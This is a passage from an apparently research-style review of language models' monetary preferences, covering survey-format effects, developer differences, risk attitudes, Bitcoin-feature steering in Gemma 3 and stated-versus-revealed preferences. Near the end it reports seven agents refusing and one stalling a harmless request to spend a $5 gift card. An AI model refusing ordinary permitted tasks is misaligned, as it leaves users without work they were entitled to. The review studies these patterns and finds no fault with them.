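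Mazeika and colleagues see the hyperbolic pattern as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The pattern also fits poorly with their claim that larger models are more coherent, because hyperbolic discounters change their minds as time passes. With the numbers above, the model would take $1,000 today over $1,030 next month, but would choose $1,030 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12. A year later, it would reverse that second choice. People often behave this way and economists have written about it at length, so a model could have learned the pattern from descriptions of human impatience. The longest delay in the test is five years, the same as in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's savings question. But the test fixes the sum the model will receive, so it measures patience separately from any view about which instrument will keep its value.

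### What changes when the survey changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models have stable cultural values. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature zero.

In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

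Another experiment tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs of these letters. The researchers varied four things:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
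- whether it gave reasons before its rating

With six cultural dimensions, this makes 24 tests, 14 of which showed a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had the largest measured effect, on whether the models favoured a long-term outlook. The effect sizes may be misleading because the formula for two-way comparisons multiplies each average by its share of the sample before subtracting, so two identical averages would show a difference if one condition had more replies. The significance tests are more trustworthy because they account for group sizes.

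Some of these changes also alter the task. Khan and colleagues argue that a manager, an applicant and a coach should agree on what makes a good letter, but an applicant might reasonably prefer a bolder letter than a manager does. Reversing the numbered options is a cleaner test because it leaves the question the same.

### What a neutral answer does to an exchange rate

Khan and colleagues then returned to the finding about nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis and in both orders. They used a four-point scale, which required the model to favor one option, and a five-point scale, which added "No preference" in the middle.

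On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, broadly as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, but the fitted curve can be used to work out what neutral answers would imply. Every option saved one life, and ln 1 is zero, so the value of one life from country *X* is simply *b*_X. If GPT-4o is neutral between all countries, all the *b*_X are equal, and one life trades for one life. The experiment did not test larger numbers. If the model also answered "No preference" when choosing between one life and ten, as a model that declines to rank lives would, the slope *a*_X would be zero and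 the exchange rates would be undefined, because the formula divides by *a*_X.

The evidence is limited to one model and one subject, on which developers have good reason to train models to give an egalitarian answer. But the result fits the many neutral replies that Mahajan and colleagues received about abstract values.

The best defence of *Utility Engineering* starts with the fact that it averages answers over both orders of the options. If GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities, its forced answers should have favoured one letter or split at random, and averaging should have made the countries equal. They came out unequal, and did so again in the four-point test, which also used both orders. Being forced to answer does not explain why the model's answers consistently favoured particular countries. Similarly, an employer who says two groups of applicants are equally good but keeps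 hiring from one reveals something about their preferences.

This reply seems right but limited. Both formats measure a preference in the operational sense, under different sets of options, and which one is useful depends on the decision. A hospital system that may answer "no preference" should be tested with that option available. An agent with savings can't abstain so easily, because its money is always held somewhere, even if only in the account where it arrived. It can still split the money or ask its owner, so a forced choice doesn't exactly match its situation either. The reply also supports only the existence of a lean, not its size, and the ten-to-one figure still depends on the fitted curves.

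### Order within a format and between formats

A scale's high accuracy within one format does not show that the same order holds in other formats. If a model always ranked a bank deposit above gold and gold above Bitcoin when answering as a household adviser, but always reversed that order when answering as an autonomous agent, a scale fitted to either set of answers would predict every choice in that set, yet the two scales would be opposites. Wu's rankings of money under different frames somewhat resembled this reversal.

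*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave a model six personas, including a slacker, a mathematician and an evil character, and fitted a separate Thurstone scale to the choices that each persona and the default assistant made among 6,000 tasks. No correlation between any two of the seven scales exceeded 0.51 in absolute value. The study appears to have screened out personas that were too similar, so these figures probably exaggerate how much a typical change of role matters. They still show that a scale fitted to a model's default persona can poorly predict its choices in another role.

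A model can answer consistently within one format even when its answers differ between formats, so disagreement between formats does not prove randomness. GPT-4o's scale predicted 92% of unseen choices, whereas a scale fitted to coin flips would predict 50%, so its answers within that format were plainly not random. Khan and colleagues measured how far answers move between formats, and the word "randomness" in their title overstates what their experiments show. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that stability may hold in particular circumstances.

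A better test would fit a scale to answers in one format and use it to predict answers in another. Mazeika and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They refitted the scales for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the prompts into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, changing the option labels and inserting long passages of software code. The new scales correlated strongly with the old ones, which is good evidence against the view that any small change scrambles the answers. But every version still forced a choice between two outcomes, and none assigned the model a role. The outcomes also ranged in value from a coffee mug to an asteroid, and a correlation over such a wide range can stay high even if neighbouring outcomes change places.

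Their test with open questions changed the format more. They asked, for instance, which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the free reply with the values fitted from paired choices. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. The ranking from paired choices evidently carries over to open questions to some extent, though a free answer to an imaginary question is still a stated preference.

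### Later replications and alternatives to a single scale

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted a separate scale for each model on each of four subjects (religions, animal species, countries and government policies), making 28 in all. On average the scales predicted 94.4% of unseen choices, and the worst predicted 88.9%, so the pattern extends beyond the models of 2024. But three of the four subjects involved numbers of lives saved, and a simple preference for the larger number could explain many of these choices. Zhou and Ackerman then promised the models various outcomes as a reward for good work. The quality of the work did not reliably differ between outcomes the models had ranked high and those they had ranked low.

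Other studies have changed the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoided selective sampling by asking about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. This would be easy for money, since eight instruments make only 28 pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of counting replies, and gave every outcome the same variance. Sharing one variance halves the number of unknowns but requires assuming that a weekend in Paris is no harder to value than $500. The study also refitted its scales on 1,000 random resamples of the outcomes to show how much a result depends on the particular list. Exchange rates should be reported with a range from this kind of resampling.

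A scale can fit a model's choices well even if the values on it are bad. *Revealed Rationality* recommends consistency tests for language models because researchers can easily generate the questions and score the responses without correct answers. It adds that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the most basic assumption, that there is one scale. Multiple orderings are a natural idea for money, since a question that does not specify saving or spending may draw on either of two orderings. A single scale would place Bitcoin somewhere in the middle and treat the variation as noise, giving it a large σ. Two scales would always fit the original answers at least as well as one, so the fair comparison is how well each version predicts choices that were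 not used to fit it.

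## Why models from different developers answer differently

Every method so far gives different results for different models, and in the March study much of the difference was between developers. The table shows percentages of replies, averaged over each developer's models.

| Developer | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat | Lowest and highest Bitcoin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68.0 | 17.0 | 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (23.8), Claude Opus 4.5 (91.3) |
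| DeepSeek | 51.7 | 31.5 | 6.7 | R1 (32.1), V3.1 (59.5) |
| Google | 43.0 | 47.1 | 1.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (31.0), Gemini 3 Flash Preview (55.2) |
| xAI | 39.2 | 49.6 | 8.3 | Grok 3 Mini (27.4), Grok 3 (53.6) |
| MiniMax | 34.9 | 29.2 | 18.9 | M2 (26.2), M2-her (53.2) |
| OpenAI | 25.9 | 47.1 | 20.2 | GPT-5 Mini (17.1), GPT-4.1 (37.3) |

Models with low Bitcoin shares differed in which alternatives they chose. Google's models almost never chose fiat and used stablecoins instead, while OpenAI's and MiniMax's chose fiat in about a fifth of their replies.

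The developer accounts for about 55% of the variation in Bitcoin's share across the 36 models. Random groups of the same sizes as the developers' groups would account for about 14% on average, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But nearly half of the variation is between models from the same developer. Anthropic's models span 67 points, more than the 42-point gap between the Anthropic and OpenAI averages.

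### Capability is a poor predictor

The Bitcoin Policy Institute published a rising series of Claude models as a sign that more capable models choose Bitcoin more often. The series leaves out models that break the pattern. Here are all twelve, by product line:

| Line | Bitcoin's share of replies, by version |
|---|---|
| Haiku | 3: 41.3%; 3.5: 82.1%; 4.5: 23.8% |
| Sonnet | 3.5: 61.5%; 3.7: 65.9%; 4: 89.7%; 4.5: 88.5%; 4.6: 52.0% |
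| Opus | 4: 73.0%; 4.1: 69.8%; 4.5: 91.3%; 4.6: 76.6% |

Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Bitcoin's share fell by 36 percentage points and fiat's rose from zero to 27%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest capability score in the study, chose stablecoins in 56.7% of its replies and Bitcoin in 37.7%. The institute itself wrote in its notes on Gemini that the model contradicts the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin.

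The institute lists its models in order of their score on the Artificial Analysis index, which makes it possible to test the claim on the whole group. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same *n* models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's position by capability and its position by Bitcoin share. A value of 1 means that the orderings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last five models on the list come after Claude 3 Haiku, although they include the far more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, so they probably had no score. For the other 31, ρ is 0.09. Including all 36 in the published order raises it only to 0.14. With 31 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.36 in one direction or the other about one time in twenty.

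The correlation is 0.28 among the 11 scored Claude models, which is also well within the range of chance for so few models. It is −0.10 among the 20 models from other developers. Model size explains the differences no better. Grok 3 chose Bitcoin twice as often as Grok 3 Mini, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Training text, post-training, persona and role

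Models from different developers might answer differently because they differ in their pre-training text, in the post-training that makes them usable assistants, in their default personas, or in how readily they play an assigned role. These causes overlap, because post-training also creates the default persona and teaches the model to play a role.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 0324, which were built on the same pre-trained model, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the March data. V3 0324 chose Bitcoin in 56.0% of its replies and R1 in 32.1%. This 24-point gap must come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training, including teaching R1 to reason at length before it answers. Later training can therefore produce differences of about this size, though pre-training may still contribute to the differences between developers.

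MiniMax's models show a similar gap. Its four reasoning models chose Bitcoin in 26% to 35% of replies, while M2-her chose it in 53%. The institute suggests that longer deliberation makes models more conservative about money. But MiniMax optimised M2-her for dialogue and role-play, so it may have played the role of an independent digital agent more fully. Asking M2-her to advise a household would help to tell these explanations apart.

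Refusals to play the role explain only part of Claude Haiku 4.5's low Bitcoin share. Excluding its unclassified replies raises the share from 24% to 38%, still far below the shares of the other recent Claude models. The models that accepted the role may have differed in how literally they took it, and so could have answered differently even if they agreed about the merits of every instrument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that an agent without legal personhood runs a serious risk in dealing with banks, whereas GPT-5 Mini recommended Treasury bills, apparently assuming that the agent could hold them.

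Wang, Li and Chen (2025) give some reason to take this possibility seriously in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave several small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, using a neutral prompt and prompts that encouraged risk or caution. One question offers $1,000 in cash or various chances of a larger prize. The table compares two models before and after post-training. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

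| Model | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pre-trained only | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Post-training lowered the scores under the neutral prompt by only two to four points, but it had a much larger effect on how far a prompt could move them. The gap between the risk-taking and cautious scores grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. If something similar is true of views about money, models with nearly the same default view could give very different answers under a strong role prompt, the only condition the March study tested.

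Post-training can push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how models handled conflicts between social norms and personal preferences before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen models were more accepting of personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral models followed cultural norms more closely. None of the conflicts involved currencies, but the result makes it plausible that developers using broadly similar methods could produce models with different leanings.

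Bitcoin's rank jumped for a ten-year holding in two Claude models, and Wu suggests that this is a trait of the whole Claude family, perhaps from shared training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same jump, so the pattern also occurs outside that family. Two models from one developer can also differ sharply on it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked Bitcoin at 5.8 for ten years.

An open model with published versions from several stages of training would allow a better test. If a leaning towards Bitcoin already appears in the pre-trained version, the pre-training text is the likely source. If it first appears after post-training, even without an assigned role, it belongs to the default persona. If it appears only when the prompt assigns the agent role, the model's way of playing that role is the better explanation. A pre-trained model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researcher would have to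 compare the probabilities of completions.

### Alignment training and attitudes to risk

The economists Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested whether alignment, the part of post-training that makes a model behave ethically and safely, also makes it more cautious with money. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, covered 30 models and tested the effect of alignment on one of them, from Mistral. When asked how much of $10 they would put into a risky investment, the 30 models gave average answers ranging from $0.71 to the full $10.

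The later version covers 50 models and five tasks, each repeated 100 times. Models that called themselves risk-averse generally took less risk in the other tasks, and the models' ranking by risk-taking stayed fairly similar when the stakes rose a hundredfold. Ouyang and colleagues also found that models from the same family could differ strongly. They warn that an unannounced update might disrupt a firm's strategy. The drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 is consistent with that concern.

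To test whether training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest changes how much risk it takes, researchers fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on 178 examples of such replies. Mistral had the most room to change, and its score on harmlessness questions rose from 56% to 100%. In one task, it could bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much, an average gain of about 16 cents per dollar bet. After fine-tuning, Mistral's average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. With $100 to bet, it fell from $58.75 to $0.

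Across the five models, a 10% rise in ethics scores is estimated to reduce risk-taking by 2% to 8%. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on all three kinds of question and could barely improve, so this estimate depends heavily on models that changed a lot, such as Mistral.

Ouyang and colleagues also report that the caution persists when the prompt calls for risk-taking. The fully trained Mistral bet nothing even when told to love risk. A model that bets nothing under every prompt may have a fixed answer rather than a strong aversion to risk. The version trained only on harmlessness doesn't fit the claim, since it bet $9.00 when told to love risk, more than the original model's $8.16.

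It is also unclear whether the ethical content of the examples caused the change. Training on the helpfulness examples alone also made Mistral more cautious. These examples don't contain the word "risk", and Ouyang and colleagues read the result as an effect of alignment in general. It could equally mean that training Mistral on any small set of careful replies makes it more cautious. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the training changed more than its attitude to risk. Fine-tuning on 178 careful replies about cooking or grammar would be a useful comparison.

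Outside the fine-tuning experiment, the link between safety and caution is weak. An independent safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in how models ranked on willingness to take risks.

Later and parallel work has not settled the matter. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama and OLMo models they tested strongly tended to take risks. Wang and colleagues found only small differences before and after post-training when the prompt was neutral. The twelve risk-averse models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* differed within developers as well as between them. Estimated risk aversion *k* was 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini; it was 0.008 for Gemma 2 and 0.004 for Gemma 4.

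Risk aversion also explains the Bitcoin results poorly. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin most, although the developer is known for its emphasis on safety. The opposite result would be expected if alignment training makes models cautious and cautious models avoid volatile assets. The same study of portfolios found almost the same risk aversion in Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.004) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.005), but their Bitcoin shares in the March study were 24% and 52%. Perhaps the risk of a frozen account affects some models' choices more than the risk of a falling price, and a single number for risk aversion cannot distinguish the two.

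### A Bitcoin feature inside Gemma 3

Studies of answers can only narrow down where a preference comes from. Wu therefore looked inside Gemma 3 27B.

As Gemma processes a prompt, each layer holds a list of 5,376 numbers for each token. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites the list *x* in more interpretable terms:

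*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

*b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a fixed direction (another list of 5,376 numbers), and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce *x* while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero, so that a few active terms account for each token. Each *f* and its *d* together form a *feature*. The autoencoder that Wu used has 16,384 features for Gemma's layer 16.

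He looked for a Bitcoin feature by running 60 prompts through the model, 15 each on Bitcoin, cryptocurrency in general, traditional finance and subjects outside finance. He scored each feature by taking the difference between its average activity on the Bitcoin prompts and on the rest, then dividing by the typical spread. Feature 11887 scored 2.06, and the next highest scored 0.54. Feature 11887 was active on 11 of the 15 Bitcoin prompts and averaged zero in the other three categories. On 95 new prompts, it responded to all 45 about Bitcoin and weakly to 3 of the other 50.

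The feature responds to Bitcoin whether the text praises or criticises it, so it represents the topic. Nothing in the search shows that it represents approval.

Wu then steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to *x*, or subtracting it, during the order-balanced log-probability test against seven competitors. A multiple of 400 is close to the feature's usual peak on text about Bitcoin.

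| Multiple added | Comparisons Bitcoin won | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0 of 7 | −5.73 |
| 0 | 2 of 7 | −2.31 |
| +250 | 4 of 7 | +1.20 |
| +400 | 7 of 7 | +2.99 |
| +770 | 7 of 7 | +6.14 |

At a setting of 400, Gemma could still produce properly formatted answers to unrelated tasks, such as ranking planets by size. At 770, its answers to three of five such tasks broke down, so the strongest setting was damaging the model.

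Changing a model's internal activity almost anywhere may change its answers, and layer 16 is especially sensitive. More than 80% of random directions, injected at high strength, moved Bitcoin's rank. Wu therefore repeated the pairwise test with 320 controls, including other randomly chosen features and random directions. None raised Bitcoin's margin as much as feature 11887, which is strong evidence that the effect is not just a general disturbance.

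Part of the effect may still come from making the word "Bitcoin" more likely. When the model chose between the letters A and B under a reliable-money prompt, steering moved the average margin by about 2.0, from −2.04 to −0.08. In the main test, which scored the instruments' names, steering moved the margin by 5.3. A boost to the word itself would produce this kind of gap, though the prompts may also differ in other ways.

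### Instruments without names

To test whether the feature's effect depends on the word "Bitcoin", Wu removed all the names. He had Gemma compare an unnamed instrument that had a fixed supply, no issuer and a volatile price against others that resembled cash, gold, a bank deposit or a Treasury bill. Adding the feature at 400 moved the average margin towards the Bitcoin-like instrument in all nine versions of the test. Wu concludes that the feature acts on the concept of Bitcoin and not only on the name.

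Gemma's average margin went from −7.45 to −5.90, so the conventional answer went from roughly 1,700 times as probable as the Bitcoin-like one to about 365 times as probable. The Bitcoin-like instrument did not win on average in any version.

Steering might simply have made Gemma less decisive when it compared anonymous descriptions, since all the average margins moved towards zero, including the Bitcoin one. In the control pairs, Gemma's margin between a gold-like and a Treasury-like instrument fell from +4.17 to +2.85, and its margin between cash-like and deposit-like ones fell from +6.86 to +3.33. Wu instead takes these shifts, which are in the opposite direction to Bitcoin's, as evidence that the effect is specific to Bitcoin. Reduced decisiveness cannot explain the test with names, where Bitcoin's margin crossed zero and kept rising. Repeating the anonymous test with the random directions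 would show whether they weaken the margins in the same way.

### Limits of the feature

Wu found a feature that responds selectively to Bitcoin in each of four sizes of Gemma 3, but the features' effects on the models' choices differed greatly. At a multiple of 150, the feature moved the margin by 2.37 in the 27B model but by only 0.20 in the 12B model, where its effect exceeded that of only 62% of 50 random features. A model can evidently have a feature that clearly represents Bitcoin but has little influence on its choices.

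He also ran five kinds of test for a circuit, a set of connected parts, devoted to judging money, but he found none. The attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most responsible for choosing between two monetary options also handled choices between products and between environmental policies. One head in the 4B model looked promising, but the result didn't hold on new prompts. Steering with the feature changed only a small minority of answers to 12 questions about economic philosophy, so it didn't turn Gemma into a general advocate of hard money.

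Another result makes the feature harder to interpret as a liking for Bitcoin. Wu built a second direction from 12 pairs of texts that recommended or rejected Bitcoin. This direction should have captured something closer to approval, but it was almost unrelated to feature 11887. Adding it did not change Gemma's written choices, which still favored Bitcoin in 11 of 14 cases.

### From a steerable feature to an ordinary answer

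The steering experiment shows what Gemma would choose if its internal activity contained more of this Bitcoin direction than usual, but not why it chooses as it does when nobody interferes. Wu acknowledges that his results do not show that Gemma uses the feature in ordinary processing.

Suppression addresses the question more directly, because removing something the model relies on should change its answer. But subtracting 400 everywhere also disturbs the model in a new way, by pushing the activity below zero at tokens where the feature was inactive. Setting the feature to zero only where it is active would be a cleaner test. Another check by Wu suggests that the push acts directly on the model's activity rather than through the feature as the autoencoder measures it.

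He has separate, more direct evidence about ordinary answers. Using a replacement model, an approximation of Gemma built from interpretable parts, he traced what contributed to answers about Bitcoin and gold. In five of six prompts that named neither asset, features for both became active before the answer, and their relative influence changed with the framing and matched the eventual choice. Removing a feature for one asset usually made that asset a less likely answer. This suggests that Gemma recalls several candidates and uses general-purpose mechanisms to compare them. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and he did not connect these features to feature 11887.

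These findings cannot yet explain why Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin more than twice as often as OpenAI's. Those models' weights are private, so outside researchers cannot look for a similar feature in them. Even in Gemma, finding the feature doesn't show where it came from, because any model trained on enough text about Bitcoin probably needs some way to represent it. Comparing the pre-trained and finished versions of the same open model would be more informative. If the feature were equally active in both but affected choices only in the finished version, its influence would probably come from post-training.

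## Whether answers predict what models recommend or buy

To find out whether a model's leaning towards Bitcoin affects anyone's money, a researcher has to compare the model's answers in scenarios with what it recommends to users and what it buys when it can spend. Even a full account of where the leaning came from would not show whether it has this effect.

Answers can predict what models recommend or buy in two ways. First, the models that name Bitcoin most often in scenarios should also recommend or buy it most often. Second, the share of Bitcoin in a model's answers should match the share in its advice or purchases. If every model bought half as much Bitcoin as its answers implied, the answers would rank the models correctly but predict twice the actual demand. Nobody appears to have checked either kind of prediction with the March scenarios, so the evidence comes from experiments on advice,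 spending and shopping.

### Portfolio advice for 324 investors

Wu had Gemma 3 27B divide a budget among nine instruments for each of 324 invented investors, who differed in risk tolerance, time horizon, local inflation, access to banks and investment goal. The instruments were dollar cash, a bank deposit, a Treasury bill, gold, a share index fund, a property fund, Bitcoin, Ethereum and the stablecoin USDC. He repeated the task while amplifying or suppressing the Bitcoin feature he had found inside the model.

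| | No steering | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share in Bitcoin | 8.47% | 13.69% | 3.90% |
| Median share in Bitcoin | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Investors given any Bitcoin | 56.2% | 78.1% | 40.1% |
| Investors given more than 20% Bitcoin | 8.0% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Average share in all crypto | 22.33% | 23.61% | 16.19% |

Without steering, Gemma's advice to savers allocated less to Bitcoin than the 11.1% it would have received in an equal split. Yet Gemma had placed Bitcoin in its top three in every usable ranking for an autonomous economic agent, so those rankings predicted its advice to savers poorly.

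The two results are compatible. An investor can think Bitcoin is the best asset for her purpose and still hold only 5% of her money in it, because its price might halve. Rankings don't show how much of each instrument to hold, and neither do questions that ask for a single instrument, like most of the March savings scenarios. The owner of the money also changed between the two results, from a program to a person. Asking Gemma to allocate a budget for an autonomous agent would show which of these differences matters more.

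Gemma recommended more Bitcoin to investors with a higher tolerance for risk. It also put more than 15% of the portfolio in crypto for 33 of the 108 low-risk investors, but the crypto total appears to include USDC, so we can't tell from this figure how many of them were exposed to large price swings.

Amplifying the feature raised Bitcoin's share for 182 investors, lowered it for 14 and left it unchanged for 128. None of 50 randomly chosen features had as large an effect. About three-quarters of the average increase in Bitcoin's share came from other crypto holdings, so the steering mostly changed which crypto Gemma recommended.

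Wu's earlier test would not have predicted even the direction of this change. When Gemma chose between Bitcoin and one competitor at a time, with the choice framed as an investment, the same amplification moved its average margin slightly away from Bitcoin. When Gemma divided a portfolio, which is also an investment question, amplification moved money towards Bitcoin. In open-ended advice, amplification raised the number of replies with a substantive section on Bitcoin from 0 to 4 out of 10, but none recommended Bitcoin first. Suppression also raised the number, to 2, so ten replies are probably too few to interpret.

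### Leanings in investment advice

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of such advice by number of models. It collected portfolio recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles, which varied in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience. The models generally gave suitable advice tailored to the investor, and larger models tailored it more. The study found no evidence of gender discrimination, but some results were consistent with home bias, the habit of investing too much in one's own country.

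Fieberg and colleagues also found that the recommended portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed benchmarks. This is limited evidence of skill, because a model may have learned from its training text which investments did well. The finding that advice varies with the client is more relevant here, because a model that applied one fixed view of the best money to everyone would give much the same portfolio to a cautious beginner and an experienced risk-taker.

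A model can adapt the level of risk to the client and still favour particular products at each level. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven models and found that they consistently favoured specific investments, such as Apple shares. A preference for Bitcoin could work the same way, appearing only for clients whose profile allows for a volatile asset.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for leanings by giving six models evenly balanced evidence. For each of 427 large American companies, a seventh model invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell the shares, each predicting a 5% price move. The six models then had to answer "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the reasons in random order. The preference score for a company was

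π = |*N*_buy − *N*_sell| / 10.

A model that flipped a coin would average about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 in every sector, so it nearly always gave the same answer about a given company. GPT-4.1 was much less decisive, averaging between 0.34 and 0.48.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, but the scores show only that these models are more decisive about large companies. DeepSeek V3, for example, averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. The formula takes the absolute value, so a model that always sells a company's shares scores the same as one that always buys them.

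Another of their tests measured whether models favored momentum, the view that recent price trends will continue, or the contrarian view that they will reverse. Each view supported buying half the time. All six models favored the contrarian view more often, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them.

The researchers then strengthened the evidence against each model's leaning. When all of the evidence pointed the other way, the models nearly always changed their answer. When it was mixed, they changed much less often, even if most of it opposed their leaning. In the test of investment styles, the opposing reasons eventually predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones only 5%, yet most models switched in fewer than 60% of trials.

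If monetary leanings behave similarly, a model's preference for Bitcoin would have little effect on its advice to a client who needs the money next month, but could decide its advice to one whose circumstances don't clearly favour any instrument. However, the evidence in this experiment was artificially simple, and Lee and colleagues warn that a reasoning model could calculate an answer by comparing the stated percentages.

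Outside opinions can also override a model's leaning. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' investment judgements agreed with analysts' ratings much more often when those ratings appeared in the input. A bank that gives a model its own research notes may therefore get answers that repeat the bank's views, even if the model would have answered differently in a neutral scenario.

Users' questions vary too. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own prompts for spending and investing advice, then simulated the lifetime results of following that advice. Researchers could test monetary preferences in the same way, by putting ordinary people's savings questions to the models from the March study and checking whether the models that chose Bitcoin most often as agents also recommend it most often to people.

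### Stated and revealed preferences in the same models

Most direct comparisons of what models say about themselves with what they do concern personality or moral values. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) paired questionnaire statements about four traits with written situations, and had people verify that the statements matched the situations. Across 25 models, questionnaire scores often failed to predict which models would show more of the trait in the situations. The situations were hypothetical, so the study tested whether one kind of answer predicts another, which should be easier than predicting purchases.

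*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their open-ended replies. For one trait close to helpfulness, the correlation was 0.53 when model judges rated the replies but only 0.18 when people did. With 25 models, the margin of error around 0.18 runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, ratings from model judges alone would have made the self-descriptions look fairly accurate.

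*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which assigned personas changed how models described their self-control but not how much risk they took in a card game. Even questions written for the task predicted behaviour only weakly, and the link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate sessions. Within one session, a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them.

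People are not very consistent either. The same review describes a large study in which people's answers about risk agreed across questionnaires but correlated only weakly with their behaviour in risky tasks. Their behaviour in one task also correlated only weakly with their behaviour in others. It may be unreasonable to expect one measure of a model's caution to predict everything it does with money.

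Mahajan and colleagues found a more favourable result for one Llama model, whose stated values predicted its choices in written dilemmas fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7. But they excluded neutral replies before ranking the values, so the correlation covers only comparisons in which the model chose an option. Some smaller Mistral models gave neutral replies to nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few choices to rank their values. Researchers running an equivalent test with money would have to decide how to treat an agent that leaves its balance untouched.

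In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, models had to start the task they chose, which makes their choices more convincing. All 20 models tended to avoid questions asking for product or service recommendations, and finance and insurance tasks were among the less popular kinds of work. The researchers did not first ask the models which tasks they would choose hypothetically, so the results can't show how well stated preferences predict these choices. Adding that question in a separate session would take little extra work.

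### Eleven agents with five dollars to spend

Only a few experiments give agents real money. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a real prepaid card holding $5 as a thank-you gift. They prompted each agent to spend the money online however it liked, then explain its choice. The paper was written for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference.

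| Outcome | Agents |
|---|---|
| Refused (7) | Claude Code with Opus 4.6; Gemini 3.1; Codex with GPT 5.1; OpenCode with Grok 4.1; OpenCode with MiniMax 2.5; Claude in browser chat; Claude as a browser extension |
| Stalled (1) | ChatGPT's browser agent in incognito mode |
| Donated (3) | Codex with GPT 5.3, to the Wikimedia Foundation; ChatGPT's browser agent with memory, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation; the same agent without memory, to Médecins Sans Frontières |

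The March study had also tested some of these models. Claude Opus 4.6 named Bitcoin in 76.6% of its replies in that study, but it declined the $5, saying that it "can't own things" and had no use for purchases. The March system prompt had prohibited this kind of disclaimer. The contrast suggests that the model's decisiveness about money depended heavily on the role it was given, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

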